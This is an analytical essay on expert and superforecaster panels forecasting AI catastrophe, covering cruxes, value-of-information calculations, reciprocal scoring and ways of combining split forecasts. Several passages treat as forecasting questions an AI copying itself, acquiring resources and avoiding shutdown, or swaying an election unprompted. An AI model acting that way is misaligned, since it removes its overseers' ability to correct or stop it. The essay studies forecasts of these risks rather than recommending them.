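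People who know less about a question should usually move more. One skeptic, forecasting the price of computing power, admitted to working "completely outside of my area of expertise" and invited corrections. On that question, the skeptics should have moved a lot towards anyone who knew the subject. The rule is harder to apply to the chance of catastrophe than to technical side questions like this one, because it's hard to say who knows less. Technical knowledge and knowledge of how often dramatic predictions come true both matter there. Superforecasters may know more about the latter, although several concerned participants also had strong forecasting records.

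People in the same camp shouldn't all revise their forecasts in the same direction unless they have all learned the same thing. In 2023, the skeptics met this standard more clearly than the concerned camp, whose members revised their forecasts only downward, partly because of the same political news.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in both camps how various events before 2030 would change their forecasts. Everyone in the concerned camp agreed that seven of the events would make them less worried and two would make them more worried. The skeptics disagreed more among themselves and were more likely to say that an event would make no difference.

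Such unanimity can arise without groupthink. One of the seven events was that experts chosen by the concerned camp would endorse a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. We would expect anyone worried about that problem to be relieved. But the unanimity also means that the concerned camp's forecasts would tend to rise and fall together, so if its members misread such an event, they would all be wrong together.

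Each side should also be able to state the other's case. The two camps did this fairly well in 2023, but the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned camp's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The skeptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so the camps start from opposite ideas about which outcome needs more explanation.

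The gap may be less serious than it looks, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making that argument. The skeptics also thought one of the best arguments for concern was that people should be cautious about extreme dangers even when they're unlikely, which the concerned camp emphasized much less. Skeptics could accept this argument without changing their forecasts, because it is a good reason to act on a small risk rather than evidence that the risk is large.

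### Measuring what would change someone's mind

Panelists can make progress by agreeing on what evidence would change their minds, even if their main forecasts stay far apart. To compare possible cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate each one's value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn about the main question from the crux's answer. The calculation uses a standard measure of uncertainty,

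H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero for someone who is certain and largest for someone at 50%. Suppose a forecaster at p gives the crux a chance c of being true, and would move to p₁ if it's true and p₂ if it's false. Then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₂)]

This is her uncertainty today minus the uncertainty she expects to have left. Dividing it by H(p) gives the share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove.

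In the earlier examples, a concerned forecaster at 25% and a skeptic at 1% each face a crux with a 20% chance of being true. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of the concerned forecaster's uncertainty and about 9% of the skeptic's. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to represent how informative the median participant in each camp found her own best crux, so even resolving that crux would leave her with more than 90% of her uncertainty.

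An alarming event can be a poor crux if it's very unlikely. The median skeptic would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if, by 2030, AIs killed large numbers of people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. But she gave this only about a 0.25% chance of happening, so she expected to learn almost nothing by waiting to find out. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags".

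Other events are likely enough but wouldn't change the typical participant's mind. Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. These subjects often come up in discussions of AI, but debating them would probably have done little to settle this disagreement.

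The value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect a crux's answer to reduce their disagreement. It's negative if they should expect to end up further apart. When they disagree about the crux's probability, Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise between the two estimates.

### Why learning the same fact may not bring people closer

Suppose the concerned forecaster and the skeptic from the last example both give a 20% chance to the same crux, such as evaluators catching an AI with dangerous abilities before it does any damage. If evaluators catch one, the concerned forecaster may be relieved that the tests work, while the skeptic may be alarmed that such an AI exists. Some concerned participants in 2023 said that a discovery like this would reassure them.

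| | Chance | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Crux is true | 20% | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 points |
| Crux is false | 80% | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 points |
| Average of the two | | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

If the crux is true, the two nearly agree, with a gap of 2.83 points. If it's false, which is four times as likely, their gap grows from today's 24 points to 29.29. The average gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, so they have no reason to expect the answer to bring them closer on average. An observer who saw the gap grow might think they had ignored the evidence, even though both had updated correctly.

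This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let the concerned forecaster move to a₁ or a₂ and the skeptic to b₁ or b₂. If both give the crux a chance c, their average gap afterwards is

c(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c)(a₂ − b₂) = [ca₁ + (1 − c)a₂] − [cb₁ + (1 − c)b₂]

Each bracket on the right equals one person's forecast today, because nobody can expect their forecast to move in a particular direction on average. So the average gap afterwards equals the gap today.

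The calculation assumes that the concerned forecaster's estimate stays above the skeptic's whatever the answer is. If the answer could reverse their order, their expected gap is larger than today's. A similar rule holds for the logarithmic measure of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues use. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, learning the answer cannot reduce their expected disagreement on that measure.

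Two people can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether or not the boom happens, the gap between them will fall from 39 points to less than one, because nearly all their disagreement is about how likely the boom is.

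The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no crux like this, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because Alice and Bob could easily know that the boom is their crux and still be unable to agree on how likely it is.

If panelists come to agree on how likely a crux is but their main forecasts stay apart, they have learned that their disagreement must be about what the crux would mean, or about something else entirely. They can then stop arguing about whether the crux will happen.

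### What the camps' cruxes showed

The two camps in the 2023 collaboration had largely different cruxes. The concerned camp's best cruxes included war between major powers and a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The skeptics' best ones included progress in technologies that could kill everyone, and whether an AI would intentionally influence a democratic election without being told to. Much of the evidence that would matter to one camp would therefore do little to persuade the other.

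Each camp's best crux before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned camp, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own risk estimate to 6% if it happened. The median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their opinion might not mean much.

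The skeptics' best crux was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. The concerned camp would also update, by much more than the skeptics would if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

When members of a camp rely on one another this much, they may all wait for someone else to update first. The camp's view can then stay the same even when many members have begun to have doubts.

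The alignment researchers' opinions would probably also push the camps apart. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair for this question, whom they call Riley and Claire. Riley, from the concerned camp, started at 30% and would move to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, was at practically zero and would stay there. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, they would both expect their disagreement to grow from 30 points to about 33.

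The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could work out how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of the question's two versions was the best such crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

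The typical pair for this crux was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned camp.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise between their chances is about 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before.

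All of this narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the crux is. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is right and falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. Blake can therefore expect the two of them to converge, mostly because Yael will probably be reassured, while Yael has no reason to expect convergence. Any convergence would come almost entirely from Yael, since Blake would hardly move whatever the answer was.

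Several cruxes together might narrow the gap by more than 5%. The organizers didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of events, so nobody can calculate how much. The cruxes probably overlap, since an AI that can copy itself is more likely to have other dangerous abilities, and in that case their effects can't simply be added up.

The participants didn't always agree on what a piece of evidence would mean. One question that mattered a lot to the concerned camp was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Both camps were divided on what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants said it would make them more worried about AI, eight said less worried, and four said it wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough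 to be dangerous.

The organizers asked about METR's findings twice, first as a ten-minute forecast and then as a more careful one that took about an hour. The concerned camp's median probability of a yes fell from 40% to 25%, while the skeptics' stayed at 1%. The median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe after a yes rose from 0.25% to 1%. It is encouraging that the camps moved somewhat closer on both how likely the discovery was and how much it would matter, but this is only one question, and its wording changed slightly between the two versions.

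### What the leading crux can show by late 2026

The question about METR's findings can't resolve as a no until December 31, 2030. It could resolve as a yes earlier, but only if an evaluator concluded that AI has all three abilities and can avoid being shut down "in the wild". An AI that resisted shutdown in a staged test but couldn't acquire resources wouldn't count. Borderline results could easily lead to disputes about whether the question had resolved. One participant warned in 2023 that the forecast would vary "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown.

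Forecasters don't have to wait for the final answer before they update. Suppose Yael thought that the discovery was equally likely to come at any point before the deadline. If there were still no yes halfway through, in early 2027, and no other relevant news, Yael's chance of a yes should have fallen from 31.5% to about 19%. The forecast of catastrophe should then have fallen from 22.9% to

0.19 × 30.5% + 0.81 × 19.4% = 21.5%

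Someone who expected dangerous abilities to appear mainly at the end of the decade should lower her forecast by less. If AI improved faster than she expected, or evaluators found two of the three abilities, she might reasonably raise it instead.

If the answer turns out to be yes, the forecasts from 2023 will test the skeptics much better than their behavior during the debate did. The median skeptic said that a yes would raise their forecast to about 1%, ten times the original. Anyone who said this and then stayed at 0.1% would need to explain why.

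Skeptics could have a good reason not to move. One pointed out that an AI might have the three abilities "only barely", and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Much else will also have happened by then, so nobody should expect forecasts to land exactly where people predicted. But if most skeptics found a reason not to move, it would be hard to believe that they had been open to persuasion in 2023.

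Researchers need new forecasts from the same 22 people to find out whether events since 2023 have changed anyone's views. Surveys of other experts and superforecasters can show how opinion has changed, but not whether these participants changed their minds for the reasons they said they would.

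## How can a panel share arguments without copying, and how should it report a split?

A panel can share arguments without much copying if its organizer collects private forecasts first, lets panelists read each other's reasons before their numbers, and asks everyone to explain why they did or didn't change their forecast. If the panel is still split, the organizer should publish each camp's forecast as well as a combined one. In the 2023 collaboration, the choice of formula for combining forecasts could move the result from 12% to 1.7%, a much bigger change than eight weeks of debate produced.

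### Procedures that discourage copying

Recording private forecasts first is the easiest protection, since the organizer can always go back to them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-week tournament on COVID-19 policies in which forecasters spent the first four days without access to message boards or the crowd's forecasts. The best evidence for this practice comes from Estimize, where the consensus on company earnings was more accurate when users couldn't see one another's numbers.

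A forecasting website can't collect everyone's forecasts at the start, because people find a question at different times. Metaculus has hidden the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't sway the next ones. But someone who arrives a month later sees the crowd's forecast before entering her own. A site can protect latecomers too by hiding the crowd's forecast from each person until she has entered one, as Estimize came to do. It also has to keep a record of that first forecast, since she may revise it towards the crowd's a minute later.

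The case for showing reasons before numbers rests mostly on common sense. Suppose a panelist who forecasts 1% learns that a colleague forecasts 30%. She may read his reasons as excuses for an absurd figure, or as permission to move towards it. If she reads the reasons first, she has to judge them before she knows his number. In the Delphi experiment that compared kinds of feedback, only the forecasters who saw reasons tended to improve when they revised, but the experiment didn't test whether reasons should come before numbers. The order is also hard to keep in practice, because anyone who argues that AI will probably kill everyone roughly reveals her forecast.

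Asking panelists to explain each revision makes it harder for them to drift towards the group unnoticed. We know from such explanations that half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023 credited the response to GPT-4 rather than the skeptics. But if only people who revise their forecasts have to explain themselves, leaving a forecast unchanged takes less effort. Delphi studies often do the reverse and ask only people whose answers are far from the median to justify them. An organizer can avoid both problems by asking everyone for an explanation.

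The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, combines several of these steps. Experts research a question and give private forecasts. They then see one another's forecasts without names, discuss with a facilitator why the forecasts differ, and privately forecast again. The organizer averages the second forecasts.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people, who forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' average forecasts were almost always more accurate than individuals' forecasts, and the forecasts improved further after discussion. Fourteen questions about one reef can't show how well the protocol would work for AI risk, but part of the benefit should carry over, because discussion helped people notice that they had understood the same question differently.

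Panels that don't talk can easily miss that their members have read a question differently. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. If two panelists disagree only because one has misread the question, a short conversation can resolve the disagreement without either conforming to the other's view.

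### A test with AI agents

People on a panel usually know many of the same things, so it's hard to tell whether discussion spreads information or only opinions. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* by using AI agents and controlling what each one read. They gave 375 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket to three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, with up to 30 documents per question. All three saw the more relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest so that each agent had some that the others lacked. The agents forecast alone, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

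| Setup | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Different evidence, forecasts and reasons exchanged | 0.178 |
| Different evidence, only forecasts exchanged | 0.211 |
| Different evidence, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Same evidence for all, forecasts and reasons exchanged | 0.193 |
| Different evidence, a third round added | 0.196 |

Exchanging reasons reduced the error by about 14%, while exchanging only numbers didn't help. A third round undid most of the gain. Li and colleagues think the agents had already shared most of their information by then, so the extra round only moved them towards a consensus.

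These figures are less precise than they look. When the researchers ran the main setup three times with the same model, the error averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Without exchange, the error averaged 0.208. Exchanging reasons therefore probably helped, but the benefit of giving agents different evidence is less certain, because agents with the same evidence scored 0.193. The main setup beat an ordinary debate among agents with identical evidence by a statistically significant margin, but that comparison appears to use the 0.178 result rather than the 0.189 average.

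Agents who exchange only numbers can sometimes learn more about the answer, although Li and colleagues argue that they never can. In the urn example, the others can work out exactly which marble a person drew from the probability she announces. They can infer much less from a number that summarizes a dozen news articles, which may be why exchanging numbers didn't help here.

The agents are a poor stand-in for an AI risk panel. They were copies of the same model, so they would probably interpret a document the same way once they heard about it, whereas the camps in 2023 often knew the same argument and disagreed about how strong it was. The agents also had no careers or reputations that depended on the answer. Still, organizers could borrow the idea of dividing up the evidence. The skeptics in 2023 got a shared reading list. If each panelist had instead investigated a different subject and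 reported back, they would have had more to tell one another.

### Paying people to predict another panel

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-run questions, lets an organizer pay forecasters without waiting until 2100. In the method's original form, the organizer splits skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

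Its designers argue that a forecaster's best strategy is to work out the truth, because she should expect the other team to do the same. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could win by all saying zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too to match her answer.

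This works only if everyone believes that careful people reach the same answer, an assumption Karger and colleagues state openly. The assumption is reasonable for many questions, but on AI catastrophe, the two camps of careful people reached 0.12% and 20%.

Their mathematical model depends on a similar assumption. In it, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π. Her best report is

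(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

In the model, she has no reason to think that the others will be higher or lower than she is, so she expects their estimate to equal hers and reports what she believes. But suppose a skeptic believes the chance of extinction is 0.1%, expects the others to say 3%, and cares equally about both goals. She will report 1.55%, halfway between her own belief and what she expects them to say.

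The designers recognize that people may skew their answers if they think the other team is biased or lacks information. They recommend choosing forecasters with strong records and putting them in large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who finds it won't change the team's median unless she persuades her teammates that the article matters.

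On ordinary questions, reciprocal scoring works about as well as paying for accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win $100 for being accurate, some for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and some by chance. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the average of the random-prize group. Lower is better.

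| Prize for | Error of central forecast | Error of whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant for the central forecasts, but it was for the whole range, where reciprocal scoring did slightly worse. The questions were also easy for the method, since someone guessing what superforecasters think the temperature will be in three weeks can hardly do better than check the weather records. The experiment doesn't show what people do when they think the other panel is wrong.

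The COVID-19 tournament comes closer to that. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters each estimated how many deaths various policies would prevent, and their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83 although the teams never communicated. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there had been almost 317,000 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

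Asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of other people's removes most of the pressure to report a common view as their own. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes pairing each long-run question with one about what the other team will say. Forecasters then learn within days how well they predicted each other. The 2022 tournament did this, so its payments rewarded people for knowing what others think about 2100, and only indirectly for thinking hard about it themselves.

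*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* discusses measuring skill by comparing people's forecasts with those of their peers, since luck affects outcomes. Organizers shouldn't use such scores to decide whose forecast deserves more weight. In the 2022 tournament, comparing each forecast of extinction from AI with the whole group's median would have made many AI experts look unskilled merely because superforecasters outnumbered them.

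### Four combined forecasts from one panel

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the concerned camp's median was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Four standard ways of combining the panel's final forecasts produce very different results.

| Formula | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 22 forecasts | 12% |
| Mean of the two camps' medians | 10% |
| Median of all 22 forecasts | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the two camps' medians | 1.7% |

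The mean depends almost entirely on the concerned camp. If all eleven skeptics had said zero, it would have fallen only from 12.1% to 11.9%. A skeptic who thinks the risk is one in a million therefore has nearly the same effect on the mean as one who thinks it's one in a thousand.

The median is halfway between the highest skeptic's forecast, 2%, and the lowest concerned participant's, 2.4%, so nobody on the panel gave that forecast. The median depends heavily on how many people the organizers invite from each camp. With fifteen concerned participants and seven skeptics, it would have fallen among the concerned camp's forecasts.

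The geometric mean of odds averages forecasts on the log-odds scale. The odds for 20% are 0.25, and for 0.12% they are about 0.0012. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. Differences between small probabilities can change the result greatly. If the skeptics' median had been a hundred times lower, the combined forecast would have been about ten times lower, at 0.17%. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero, regardless of the others. At least one skeptic in 2023 was at practically zero, so combining all 22 forecasts this way would first require deciding how to handle hers.

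One advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the organizer combines the forecasts before or after the camps update on evidence whose strength they agree on. Suppose both camps see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The geometric mean rises from 1.7% to about 15% in either order. With the ordinary mean, the order changes the result. If the camps update first, their forecasts become 71% and 1.2%, which average 36%. If the organizer averages the original forecasts to get 10% and then updates that, the result is 53%.

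This difference arises because averaging the updated forecasts equally ignores which camp expected the evidence more. Someone who uses the mean because she thinks either camp could be right should trust the concerned camp more after seeing the evidence, since they had thought it more likely than the skeptics did.

Choosing whose forecasts to include can matter as much as choosing the formula for combining them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, using a scale where zero means equally good. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Leaving out weak forecasters helps a lot when there's a record to judge them by, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe.

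### Correcting for evidence that people share

Averages tend to be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people each draw a red marble from the urn. Both say there's a 67% chance that the urn is mostly red, so their average is also 67%. Someone who had seen both marbles would say 80%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem with their own pooling method, noting that an average of well-calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated.

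Extremizing is a correction that pushes the combined forecast further from 50%, for example by raising its odds to a power greater than one. In the urn example, squaring the odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. But if both people had looked at the same marble, 67% would have been right, and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

For AI risk, extremizing can push the forecast in either direction, depending on the assumed starting point. Squaring the odds of the panel's 1.7% reduces it to 0.03%, but this assumes that someone with no evidence would start at 50%, which makes little sense for human extinction. If the starting point were 0.1%, the panel's evidence would have raised the odds about 17-fold, and squaring that increase would give a forecast of 23%. There's little reason to extremize anyway, since the two camps share much of their evidence and mostly disagree about how to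 interpret it.

Li and colleagues used a related method, giving each AI agent more weight the further its forecast was from 50% on the log-odds scale. This suited their questions, since the most extreme quarter of the forecasts pointed to the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 63% for the least extreme quarter. If the same formula were applied to the medians of the two AI risk camps, the skeptics would count almost five times as much as the concerned camp and the combined forecast would be 0.3%, even though a forecast close to zero isn't evidence that the forecaster knows more about AI.

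Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a more careful correction in 2019, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each person gives her own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. The organizer uses the prediction to judge how much of the estimate came from information that everybody has.

For example, suppose a public report suggests that the answer to some question is 10, while people's private evidence averages 20. If people give the report and their own evidence equal weight, their estimates average 15, which counts the report far too heavily, since it's only one piece of evidence. Each person knows that the others have also read the report, but has to guess at their private evidence from her own estimate. Their predictions of one another therefore average 12.5, halfway between 10 and 15. The simplest version of the correction moves the average away from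 those predictions by the size of the gap:

15 + (15 − 12.5) = 17.5

This reduces the report's share of the weight from a half to a quarter.

Reciprocal scoring already collects the predictions that this method needs. But the method assumes that people predict each other sensibly, and in the 2022 tournament, those most concerned about AI overestimated other people's forecasts. The method would treat their high predictions as a sign that shared information had pulled the panel's forecast up, and would tend to lower that forecast. But they may have overestimated only because they didn't know many skeptics.

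### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel handles disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel mostly avoids copying because its members answer surveys instead of debating. In the first three surveys, 339 experts and 60 superforecasters gave forecasts and written reasons, with prizes for the best explanations. Without a debate, a talkative panelist can't sway the others, but a panelist with a good argument can't correct them either.

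The panelists' forecasts aren't completely private, either. The Institute publishes the results and plans to repeat some questions every year, so a panelist answering a question for the second time can look up what the others said the first time.

Repeated surveys show how much people move without a debate, which the 2022 and 2023 exchanges couldn't measure because they had no comparison group. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their forecast from nine months earlier. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. One point is a big difference on this scale, so many of those who stayed within it may still have changed their minds noticeably.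 But the results suggest that people's general views about AI change slowly even when AI is changing quickly, and that the 2023 panelists might have moved just as little if they had never met.

Murphy and colleagues report the spread of forecasts as well as the median. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert says 18%, a quarter of experts say 9% or less, and a quarter say 30% or more. They also divide the total variation into two parts:

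total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

The first part is how unsure individuals are, and the second is how much they disagree. Across all questions of this type, disagreement accounts for 51% of the total. Reporting the two parts separately is useful because they call for different responses. If everyone is unsure, the panel needs more evidence, but if confident people contradict each other, someone should find out why.

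They also check whether the experts who replied resemble those they invited. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these people less weight to match the invited group did not meaningfully change the overall results. The adjustment could matter much more on a question that divides people as sharply as AI extinction does.

It's easy to confuse predictions about a panel with predictions about the world. One of the panel's questions asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" may think there's almost no chance that most of them will. The Institute revised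 its report after readers pointed this out.

### One number or two?

Decision-makers often want a single probability because they have to compare costs and benefits. Suppose a government is considering a program that would remove a tenth of the risk of AI catastrophe, and thinks the program is worth its cost if the risk is at least 5%. It should pay for the program if it uses the panel's mean of 12%, but not if it uses the median or the geometric mean. Whoever chose the formula would therefore have decided whether the program gets funded, probably without knowing it.

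With both camps' forecasts, the government can decide for itself how much to trust each side. If it thinks there's a chance w that the concerned camp is right, and otherwise trusts the skeptics, its own estimate should be

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

The program is then worth paying for if w is at least about 25%. A minister may struggle to judge how likely the concerned camp is to be right, but that is easier to debate than whether to use a geometric mean.

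Reporting both camps' medians also lets readers see when the disagreement doesn't matter. A program worth its cost at a risk of 0.1% would be justified at either median. One skeptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues thought a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same response, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The median skeptic's forecast was well below 1%, so this argument would settle some decisions but not all.

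Publishing two numbers lets readers pick the one they already liked. An organizer can make this harder by also publishing one combined forecast, using a formula chosen before any forecasts come in. The report should give each camp's size and its private and revised forecasts next to the combined one, so that readers can see how much the debate changed the forecasts and recalculate the result if they disagree with the formula.
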